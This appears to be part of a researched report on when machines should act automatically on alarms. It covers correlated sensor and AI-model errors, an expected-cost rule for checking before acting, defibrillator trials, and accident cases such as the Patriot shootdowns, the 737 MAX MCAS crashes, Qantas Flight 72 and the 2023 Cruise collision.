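*Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists estimates of how often redundant components in American nuclear plants fail together. For components installed in pairs, both failed in 4.7% of failure events from 1980 to 1995 and in 1.75% from 1995 to 2005. This means that when one component failed, its partner also failed about 3% to 9% of the time. These figures are for equipment failures rather than false alarms, so they show only that 10% is not far-fetched. If false alarms overlapped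 as often, a joint alarm in the example would be real between 53% and 74% of the time.

Common-cause errors can even make a machine reject the one sensor that is right. On November 5, 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board was climbing after takeoff from Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at nearly the same reading. These sensors measure the angle at which the air meets the wing, and the wing stalls if the angle is too steep. Germany's air accident investigators, BFU (2015), describe what happened next:

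1. The flight computers relied on the first two sensors, which agreed with each other.
2. As the aircraft flew faster, the angle at which the computers would step in to prevent a stall became smaller, as designed. It eventually fell below the frozen reading.
3. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft was soon losing 4,000 feet a minute although the co-pilot was pulling back on the stick.
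4. About a minute after the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers rejected the third sensor because it disagreed with the two frozen ones.

The captain stopped the descent by pulling the stick all the way back. The crew then had to keep pulling for most of an hour, until technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed one of the frozen readings. The aircraft landed safely. The manufacturer examined the sensors with BFU present and found nothing to explain the blockage. A later US rule required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors on this family of aircraft.

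AI models that check one another may also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the models' errors are about the same size, averaging all three reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they were accurate or came from the same developer. The models in the forecasting study are old by now, but better models won't solve the problem if greater accuracy makes their errors more alike. Neither study measured false alarms about rare events.

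### A rule for waiting

Knowing that an alarm is 9% or 50% likely to be real does not settle whether to act on it. That also depends on the cost of each mistake and on how much a check would help. The calculation needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the alarm is real.
- L is the loss from delaying the response to a real event while someone checks.
- m is the share of real events that the check wrongly rejects.
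- B is the further loss when the check rejects a real event.
- q is the share of false alarms that the check catches.
- C is the harm of acting on a false alarm.

Acting at once does harm only if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Checking first has two costs. If the alarm is real, the delay costs L, and the check adds an average of mB by sometimes rejecting a real event. If the alarm is false, the check misses it a share (1 − q) of the time, and the machine does the harm anyway. The expected cost of checking is therefore

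p(L + mB) + (1 − p)(1 − q)C

Acting at once is better when it costs less than checking. Subtracting (1 − p)(1 − q)C from both sides leaves the rule:

act at once only if p(L + mB) > (1 − p)qC

The left side is the loss that checking causes when the event is real, and the right side is the harm that checking prevents when the alarm is false. The rule assumes that the check itself is free and that acting on a real alarm does no harm.

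The boiler-room valve is easy to reopen. As before, a false alarm costs $200 and a fire costs $1 million. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to check, and this delay adds a 2% chance of a fire, so L is $20,000. Suppose also that the operator recognises 90% of false alarms but wrongly dismisses 1% of real leaks, each of which costs a further $980,000. With a single sensor, p is 9%. Checking therefore loses an average of about $2,680 per alarm on real leaks and saves about $164 on false alarms, so the valve should close at once. The same is true whenever p is above 0.6%, so the valve should close at once even if 99 out of 100 alarms are false.

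In a hypothetical irreversible case, an air-defence battery protecting a base detects an object on radar that is either a missile, which would kill 20 people, or an airliner with 150 on board. Firing at once would save 18 of the 20 on average. Checking flight plans and calling the aircraft takes half a minute and makes the shot less likely to succeed, so firing after the check would save only 16. L is therefore 2 lives, B is 16 and C is 150. The check wrongly clears 2% of missiles and recognises 95% of airliners.

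If the probability p that the target is a missile is 50%, checking first loses an average of about 1.2 lives to missiles but saves about 71 on airliners, so the battery should wait. It should fire at once only if p is above 98.4%.

Ignoring the alarm is also an option. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should treat without testing above the upper threshold, neither test nor treat below the lower one, and test in between, letting the result decide. The rule above gives the upper threshold. For the battery, the lower threshold is about a 32% chance that the target is a missile. Below that, even if a check identifies the target as a missile, the chance of killing 150 passengers is still too high to fire.

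Using the same sensors for the valve and the battery gives the following results:

| Alarm | Chance it is real | Gas valve | Air-defence battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 9% | Close at once | Hold fire |
| Two sensors that share 10% of their false alarms | 50% | Close at once | Check first |
| Two independent sensors | 99% | Close at once | Fire at once |

The quality of the evidence hardly matters for the valve. For the battery, the choice between checking and firing depends on whether the two sensors are independent, and its owner probably can't establish that from experience.

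A shortage of time does not necessarily justify firing either. Suppose the battery has no time to check and must fire immediately or never. Holding fire then gives up all 18 lives that a shot could save, but firing at an airliner still kills 150, so the battery should fire only if p is above 89%. This threshold is lower than 98.4% because a check is no longer available, but it is still much higher than 50%.

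Some research on automation has given speed more weight. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between a person and a machine by comparing expected values, using each one's rates of misses and false alarms. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) note that this approach considered only accuracy, and they describe a 1999 model by Inagaki that gives control to the machine when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available. This model suits an engine failure during takeoff, when someone has to choose immediately between stopping and flying. The battery can also hold fire, which may be better than letting either a person or a machine fire on poor evidence.

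The threshold for firing at once also depends on how many people the missile would kill. If it would kill 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold drops from 98.4% to 38%, and the battery should fire at p = 50%. Following the rule can therefore mean shooting at something that is as likely as not to be an airliner, provided that someone has estimated a large enough loss from a missile strike.

A decision-maker who waits can also often choose again as new evidence arrives. *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (2015) simulated an official who watches for an outbreak and decides when to announce it. Each unit of delay carried a penalty of 1. When the penalty for a false announcement was 10, the best strategy waited 6.8 units on average, and 21.4% of announcements were premature. At a penalty of 20, it waited 8.9 units and 8.3% were premature; at 30, the figures were 9.6 units and 5.3%.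 A modest extra wait thus prevented most of the false announcements, though this depended on new evidence continuing to arrive.

### Defibrillators that waited longer

Implanted defibrillators provide an unusually good test of waiting. The device monitors the heart's rhythm and, if the heart beats dangerously fast, tries to restore a normal rhythm with a burst of rapid pacing or an electric shock. No person approves the treatment. False alarms typically occur when the device misclassifies a fast but less dangerous rhythm from the heart's upper chambers as one from the lower chambers.

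In the MADIT-RIT trial, Arthur Moss and colleagues randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings. The conventional setting treated rhythms of 170 beats a minute or more after a delay of at most 2.5 seconds. The high-rate setting treated only rhythms of 200 or more. The delayed setting delayed treatment by 60 seconds for rhythms of 170 to 199, 12 seconds for 200 to 249, and 2.5 seconds for 250 or more.

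| Setting | Patients who received inappropriate therapy | Patients who died |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 20% | 34 of 514 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 4% | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 5% | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

Both changes cut inappropriate therapy by about three-quarters or more, and neither appeared to increase deaths. The high-rate setting reduced the risk of death by 55%. The reduction with the delayed setting was not quite statistically significant.

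Waiting helped partly because many of the real events ended by themselves. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) notes that the new settings also reduced *appropriate* therapy without worse outcomes, which suggests that many slower dangerous rhythms stop without treatment. L in the rule was therefore close to zero for these patients, and may even have been negative if treating a real but harmless episode did damage. The simple rule ignores this possibility because it assumes that acting on a real alarm does no harm.

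Why fewer patients died is less clear. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) found in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT* that patients who had received inappropriate therapy were 2.6 times as likely to die, and those who had received appropriate shocks 6.3 times as likely. Sicker hearts may cause both shocks and deaths, so these figures do not prove that the shocks killed anyone. The American College of Cardiology had suggested that the pacing bursts might be harmful, but Ruwald and colleagues found no added risk in patients who had received only appropriate pacing. Only 71 patients died in the trial, at least 23 of them from causes unrelated to the heart, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

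The evidence for the reduction in therapy is stronger. According to NEJM Clinician, MADIT-RIT included only patients who had never had a life-threatening rhythm and who did not have atrial fibrillation, a common cause of false alarms. However, the ADVANCE III trial tested longer detection in 1,902 patients with a wider range of conditions. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* (De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno, 2026) reports that longer detection cut therapies by 37% without making patients less safe, and describes cautious settings as the modern standard.

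Waiting has killed people too. *failure to treat life threatening ventricular tachyarrhythmias* (2017) describes ten patients whose working implanted defibrillators did not promptly treat ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Five died, four needed shocks from an external defibrillator, and a late shock from the implanted device saved one. In nine of the ten, the rhythm did not meet the device's programmed criteria. Seven patients had settings that followed general recommendations but that no published trial had tested on that manufacturer's devices. For example, a rate limit that was safe in one company's device could interact with another company's rules for deciding when an episode had ended, and block a needed shock. The ten cases cannot show how often this happens, but they show that a delay tested on one machine may not be safe on another. *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS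 focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020) describes guidance that includes settings specific to each manufacturer.

Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff advised "waiting for certainty of detection", while acknowledging that devices would then miss some important rhythms.

Wearable defibrillators use a more direct check, by warning the patient before a shock and letting them hold it back by pressing buttons. De Sensi and colleagues report that in one European registry, 22 patients held back 47 treatments this way. In about half of these episodes, the device had correctly detected a sustained fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers. The check works well because a patient who can press the buttons is conscious, and so probably doesn't need a shock immediately. If the patient has passed out, the shock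 goes ahead. The same design would not suit the air-defence battery, whose crew might fail to respond because they were confused.

MADIT-RIT is a good reason to test whether a fast response is necessary, but it is a weaker guide to weapons. Doctors can observe thousands of patients and measure how often each rhythm occurs, while nobody can run a randomised trial of responses to missile attacks. A missed rhythm and a needless shock both harm the same patient, whereas a missile battery's mistakes may harm foreign passengers. Unlike a heart, an enemy may also try to fool the system.

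### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The base rate is often unknown. If the event in the first example happened on one day in 1,000, a single alarm would be real 50% of the time. If it happened on one day in 100,000, the figure would be 1%. For an event that has never happened, or has not happened for a long time, the record may be consistent with either rate. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, nearly 30,000 days ago. If the daily risk had been constant, that record would rule out only rates above about one in 10,000 days, by a standard statistical rule, and the true rate could be a hundred times lower.

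The risk of attack rises in a crisis, which makes an alarm more believable. But a crisis also brings more aircraft, jamming and damaged sensors, which cause more false alarms. An operator can't tell from peacetime data which change is larger.

An adversary makes things worse by choosing the inputs. The 0.1% false alarm rate measures how often ordinary weather and traffic fool the sensor. Suppose an enemy learns to fool both sensors and does so once every 100 days. Staged alarms would then outnumber real events by about 100 to 1, and a joint alarm would be real only about 1% of the time, however well the sensors had done in tests. The enemy could also wait to attack until the operators had learned to ignore the alarms, or design an attack that stayed below the trigger. The defender therefore cannot treat p as a fixed number, because it depends partly on how the defender responds.

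Some harms are too large to put a value on, or nobody agrees what the value should include. For example, people don't agree on how to compare losing some of the ability to retaliate with the millions of deaths a mistaken nuclear launch would cause. The rule multiplies guesses about harms this large by tiny probabilities, so a small change in either can reverse the answer.

Expected values are also most useful when losses average out. A factory that closes its gas valve hundreds of times will sometimes lose $200 but still come out ahead. A country that starts a nuclear war by mistake cannot make up the loss through later decisions. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value for this kind of choice. One criterion is to avoid the worst outcome regardless of its probability. That works for the gas valve, where the worst outcome is a fire and closing the valve costs little.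 It gives no clear answer when acting wrongly and failing to act could both be catastrophic.

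## What happens when the inputs are wrong or disagree?

An owner who knows a machine's false alarm rate still doesn't know what will cause the next false alarm. Investigators have reconstructed how bad inputs led to bad actions in four cases, which involved a missile battery, two types of airliner and a driverless car. In each case, better information was available close by, often inside the same machine, but it did not affect the decision.

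### A transponder that did not answer

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to intercept ballistic missiles, but they could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

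On the night of March 22, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what happened:

1. A Patriot radar tracked the aircraft. Its descent matched the flight profile that the computer associated with anti-radiation missiles.
2. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came.
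3. The operators' screen showed an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died.

A person took the last step, so this was not strictly an automatic response. But the machine had done the classifying, and the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. Only an IFF reply would then have ruled out a missile, and none came. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit.

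An aircraft's failure to answer an IFF query is weak evidence that it is hostile when friendly equipment often fails. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF system performed "very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If only one flight in a hundred had failed to answer, there would have been about 45 silent friendly flights for every missile engaged.

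Several pieces of evidence could have corrected the mistake. The Tornado was following the published speed and height for aircraft returning to the base. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded it. If the Tornado's power supply had failed, that code might not have helped either. Other units had a wider picture of the air traffic, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the board thought the system would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

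*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF board faulted the rules themselves for doing too little to prevent a crew from mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before firing any missile. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's later study of Patriot operators.

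According to Hawley, radar interference on April 2 produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

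The standby arrangement gave people a veto, but it also gave an order to prepare the same effect as an order to fire. The director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

Hawley attributes the shot to a misunderstanding about the system's mode, but Central Command describes a deliberate launch at what everyone believed was a missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

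Either way, the second report was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The batteries had the same type of radar and software, so the error probably had a common cause.

An Army board later decided that the director had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

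One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war a wrong shot would have been a minor worry. Patriot's radar covered much lower and busier airspace. Its operators had also focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

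### Two sensors, one of them unused

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. As the aircraft approaches a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than American regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the wing meets the air at a steep angle, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

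MCAS was meant to give the controls the right feel in conditions that airliners rarely meet, not to handle emergencies that pilots were too slow to handle themselves. It still had enough power to crash the aircraft.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on one at a time. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees higher than the right. The difference lasted from the takeoff run until the recording ended, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian investigation.

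After the crew retracted the flaps for the last time, MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in just over six minutes. The captain countered with the electric trim switch, often for about six seconds at a time, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were mostly shorter. In less than a minute, the trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, but the aircraft was losing more than 10,000 feet a minute, and all 189 people on board died.

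MCAS kept activating despite the pilots' corrections because Boeing had made the trim switch reset it. The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, explains that MCAS could act again five seconds after a pilot released the switch. Each time, it moved the stabiliser by another fixed amount, wherever the stabiliser already was.

The right-hand sensor was working throughout. Because of a software error, the cockpit display could warn that the two sensors disagreed only if the airline had chosen an optional angle indicator. The pilots instead saw that their speed and altitude readings disagreed, and the first officer spent several minutes finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. They had about nine minutes from the first nose-down push, far longer than the Patriot crew had, but they did not know what was moving the stabiliser.

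The night before, another crew had worked out how to handle the same faulty sensor on the same aircraft. The captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used the cut-out switches to turn off its electric motor. When the captain turned the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so the captain turned it off again and flew on to Jakarta with a stall warning shaking the control column for about 96 minutes. The captain told the engineer about the disagreeing instruments but not about the stall warning or the cut-out switches, so the most important symptoms were missing from the aircraft's log when the next crew took over.

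Knowing about the cut-out switches was not always enough to save an aircraft. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to give crews a revised procedure for such failures. On March 10, 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian report describes four automatic nose-down commands. The crew used the cut-out switches but could not trim the aircraft by hand, and all 157 people on board died.

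Boeing had counted on pilots to deal with a false activation. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the company followed FAA guidance in assuming pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer. They were also dealing with several other alerts and frequent calls from air traffic control, a contributing factor in the investigators' list of causes, which the Aviation Safety Network reproduces.

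The redesign changed both the evidence MCAS needs and how much it can do:

| | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Both; MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Again, five seconds after each pilot correction | Once, until the angle has returned to a low value |
| Strength | A fixed movement each time, with no overall limit | Stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone |
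| Warning of disagreement | Only with an optional display | On every aircraft |

The sensors disagreed by almost four times the new limit on the Lion Air flight and by more than ten times on the Ethiopian flight. With two sensors, the computer can't determine which one is wrong, so it disables MCAS. That is a reasonable safe default, because losing MCAS only makes the controls feel lighter in unusual manoeuvres. If both sensors froze at the same wrong angle, as two of three did on the Airbus over Bilbao in 2014, comparing them would not reveal the error. The aircraft's safety would then depend on the limits on repetition and strength.

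### Spikes that passed the filter

The flight computers on an Airbus A330 compare angle-of-attack data from three sources. On October 7, 2008, this comparison was not enough to protect Qantas Flight 72, which was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published its final report on the flight in 2011.

One of the three units that supply air data began sending some values with the label of another measurement. The flight computers received brief spikes, including angles of about 50 degrees when the real angle was about 2. The unit did not mark these values as invalid.

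The computers normally averaged the readings from the first two sources. If either one strayed too far from the middle value of the three, the filter worked as follows:

1. The computer ignored the new readings and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the bad reading persisted for a full second, the computer rejected that source for the rest of the flight.
3. If the reading returned to normal sooner, the computer went back to using the current readings when the 1.2 seconds were up.

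This method handled a single spike of any size and a sensor that failed and stayed wrong, but not a short spike followed by another 1.2 seconds later. The second spike arrived just as the computer resumed using current readings, so it entered the average without being filtered out. The computers then calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and commanded the nose down.

The captain pulled back on the stick, but at first this seemed to have no effect. The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and a smaller dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were hurt, many of them because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. Twelve of the injuries were serious. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

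The crew had about two minutes between the first false data and the first dive. During that time the autopilot disconnected and they received many contradictory warnings, including for stall and overspeed, but nothing suggested that the computers were about to push the nose down. Once the computers issued that command, the crew had no time to prevent the dive.

Two healthy sources repeatedly disagreed with the faulty one during those two minutes. The filter handled each spike as a new event and kept no count, so it treated a source that had already sent dozens of absurd values the same as one that had sent none. An engineer looking at the same record would have stopped using that source very early.

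### A car that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked too late and ran the pedestrian over. It stopped, then moved off again, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

The second movement was a pre-set response. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise told the US road safety regulator in its November 2023 recall notice that the software had wrongly classified this collision as a side impact.

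Exponent, an engineering firm hired for an inquiry that Cruise commissioned, traced the error to the moments before the collision. The software was no longer tracking the pedestrian accurately, because she was partly hidden and then moving in an unusual way, so it classified the collision as a side impact. A side camera captured the pedestrian's legs after the impact, but the software did not identify them as part of a person. The car finally stopped when it detected an imbalance between its wheels, which it treated as a mechanical fault.

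The car began to pull over within seconds, without needing anyone's approval. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. Not knowing where the pedestrian was would be reason enough for a driver to stay put, even without knowing which part of the car had been hit.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary in such cases. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for any company to expect to find just by driving test cars around a city.

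### Five ways for inputs to fail

These cases contain four kinds of input failure. A fifth, deliberate deception, appears in none of them but matters a great deal for weapons and computer security. The kinds overlap, and a single accident can involve several.

| Failure | Example | Detectable sign |
|---|---|---|
| A single source | MCAS reading one sensor | In a test, one false value is enough to start the action |
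| Unnoticed disagreement | The two sensors on the 737 MAX | Two measurements of the same thing stay apart, or one source keeps straying from the others |
| A real signal in the wrong category | The Tornado; the Cruise collision | The object stops behaving like its supposed category, or a different kind of sensor contradicts the label |
| Conditions outside the operating envelope | The Qantas spikes; Patriot among thousands of friendly flights | The inputs, or how often they occur, differ from those in the design and tests |
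| Deliberate deception | None of the four | Physically different sensors conflict, or the signal has a source or strength it should not have; sometimes no sign at all |

Reliance on a single source is the easiest of these problems to find, because engineers can see it before anyone gets hurt. An engineer can feed a false value into each input in turn in a simulator and see what the machine does. The engineer should also leave the false value in place, since the original MCAS did far more damage over six minutes than in its first few seconds.

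Disagreement is visible only while the machine is running, and someone has to set a limit on how much to tolerate. A limit that is too tight will disable a useful function whenever two good sensors differ slightly. The Qantas flight shows that the limit should cover how often sensors disagree, as well as by how much and for how long. Disagreement can also be spread over several flights, as it was on the Lion Air aircraft, and then only good maintenance records will reveal it.

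Wrong categories are harder to detect, because every sensor may be working properly. The Patriot radar measured the Tornado's path correctly, but the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. A second radar of the same kind would not have helped. Detecting the error took a different kind of evidence, such as a flight schedule or a call to headquarters. Designers can also ask what else would produce the same measurements, and how common it is. Over Kuwait in March 2003, descending friendly aircraft were much more common than Iraqi anti-radiation missiles.

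A system's operating envelope is the range of conditions it was designed and tested for. It can be obvious that a system has left this range, as when a temperature is higher than any in the tests, but the Qantas spikes were unusual only in their timing. Trained models make this harder to detect. A 2026 policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. Such a model can give wrong answers with high confidence scores, so those scores are a poor way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A separate check on how closely the new inputs resemble the training data works better, though it will miss some cases.

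Deception differs from other causes of wrong inputs because the person causing it will try to remove the signs that something is wrong. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists several methods, including corrupting a model's training data and designing inputs that fool it. A false satellite-navigation signal may be suspiciously strong, or put a ship somewhere that its speed and compass heading rule out. A careful attacker will match the real signal's strength and move the false position slowly. The defender can make this harder by using sensors that the attacker would have to fool in different ways, but agreement between them doesn't prove that the signal is genuine.

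### Bad engineering, or too much authority?

In the three civil cases, investigators and regulators did not conclude that automatic responses should be removed. The FAA allowed MCAS back into service with a second sensor and tighter limits. Airbus changed the filter on the A330 but kept the stall protection. Cruise changed what its cars did after a collision but still let them act without human confirmation.

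Much of this was bad engineering. Leaving a working sensor unused was a design error, and the Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on one sensor as a contributing factor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). But the original design also gave MCAS too much authority for a function meant to adjust the feel of the controls. Only one of the main changes to MCAS improved the evidence it acted on. The others reduced its authority by limiting how often and how strongly it could act, whatever the evidence.

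The recommendations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people asked how to repair a system will usually suggest repairs. The FAA was deciding how the 737 MAX could fly again, and the aircraft would not have met the agency's rules without MCAS. The Defense Science Board's main question about the future was whether the programme to replace Patriot could absorb the lessons of the war.

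Even so, the two bodies disagreed about the human role. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot's operators to be more involved and have more control, whereas the FAA wanted the 737 MAX to depend less on its pilots. The FAA's aim was that no foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system would require pilots to carry out a procedure quickly. It even required protection against an extremely unlikely computer fault, unrelated to the sensors, that would have needed a timely crew response.

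Both were probably right. When the inputs to MCAS disagree, it can switch itself off and leave a flyable aircraft, so a person can add little. Patriot could not safely do the same, because holding fire could let a missile through, and someone had to get the evidence that would have settled the matter from outside the machine. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Luckily, no more missiles came, but Hawley points out that this process was too slow for most ballistic missiles and effectively took Patriot out of the war.

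Hawley thinks the automatic mode is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. The Army's mistake was to use it against a few missiles in a sky full of friendly aircraft. The fault in the Patriot cases therefore lay partly in the decision to delegate, and better software alone would not have fixed it.

Giving the decision back to people would not fix the problem either. On December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea, and a second missile missed another F/A-18F by about 100 feet. Both aviators in the downed jet ejected and survived. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that investigators put much of the blame on the commanding officer's decision to fire. They also found that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of its group and that nobody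 on board had challenged the mistake forcefully enough.

Analysts disagree more deeply about whether good engineering could ever be enough. Hawley regards accidents like the Patriot shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are bound to happen in some complex systems because their parts interact in unexpected ways. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how armed forces buy and develop software. If operators can comment only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and the system enters service with hidden weaknesses and confusing displays.

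In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The US General Accounting Office found in 1992 that a small timing error in the software grew the longer the battery ran. After about 100 hours, the system was searching for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. Israel had reported the problem two weeks earlier, but the corrected software didn't reach Dhahran until the day after the attack.

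The 2003 shootdowns fit this explanation fairly well too. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and similar mistakes had appeared in operational tests. But in 2017, after the Army had changed its software and training, Hawley wrote that such mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Better development can remove the weaknesses that people find, but it does less about those that appear only in a chance combination of a particular radar, crew and aircraft.

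### What accident reports leave out

Accident investigators study failures, so their reports contain little about how often the same automation worked. Patriot is an exception, because the Defense Science Board reviewed the whole campaign. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and no ballistic missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The batteries did not fire at six other missiles, which were heading for places where they did not need to be stopped, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

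Patriot's record looks much better per sortie than per engagement. It shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500, but those two made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The rates differ because there were far more friendly flights than incoming missiles. A commander deciding whether to leave the system in automatic mode needs the 18% figure and an estimate of how many people the nine missiles it engaged would have killed.

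The ATSB found that the Qantas dives were the only known case of their kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. It could not count how many stalls the same protection had prevented, because often nobody writes a report when such a system works and the flight continues.

The missing cases also include failures. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot nearly fired on friendly aircraft in 1991, yet the Army came away more confident in the system. Lion Air's flight from Denpasar landed safely the night before the crash, and its captain's report omitted the two facts that would have alarmed an engineer most. If the next crew had also coped, the Denpasar flight might never have attracted outside attention. An operator who wants to know whether a machine should be allowed to act without confirmation therefore has to record every activation,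 including those that ended well, and find out afterwards whether each was right.

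## What happens when several automatic responses interact?

A machine can act correctly every time and still help to cause a disaster, because its actions change what other machines measure. In a cascade, each automatic response triggers the next. Owners may miss this risk even when they test carefully, because they mostly test their own machines in isolation.

### When each response is larger than the last

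Suppose the factory with the boiler room shares a gas main with two thousand others. Each has a valve that closes when the pressure in the main gets too high for its boiler, which is a sensible precaution. When one valve closes, that factory stops burning gas, which leaves more gas in the main and slightly raises the pressure for the others.

A fault shuts off 100 factories. This raises the pressure past the limit at 150 others, so their valves close. That raises the pressure further, and another 225 valves close. The table continues this loop for two more rounds and compares it with one in which each round is half the size of the one before.

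| Round | Closures, each round 1.5 times the last | Closures, each round half the last |
|---|---|---|
| Original fault | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 225 | 25 |
| 3 | 338 | 13 |
| 4 | 506 | 6 |
| Total so far | 1,319 | 194 |

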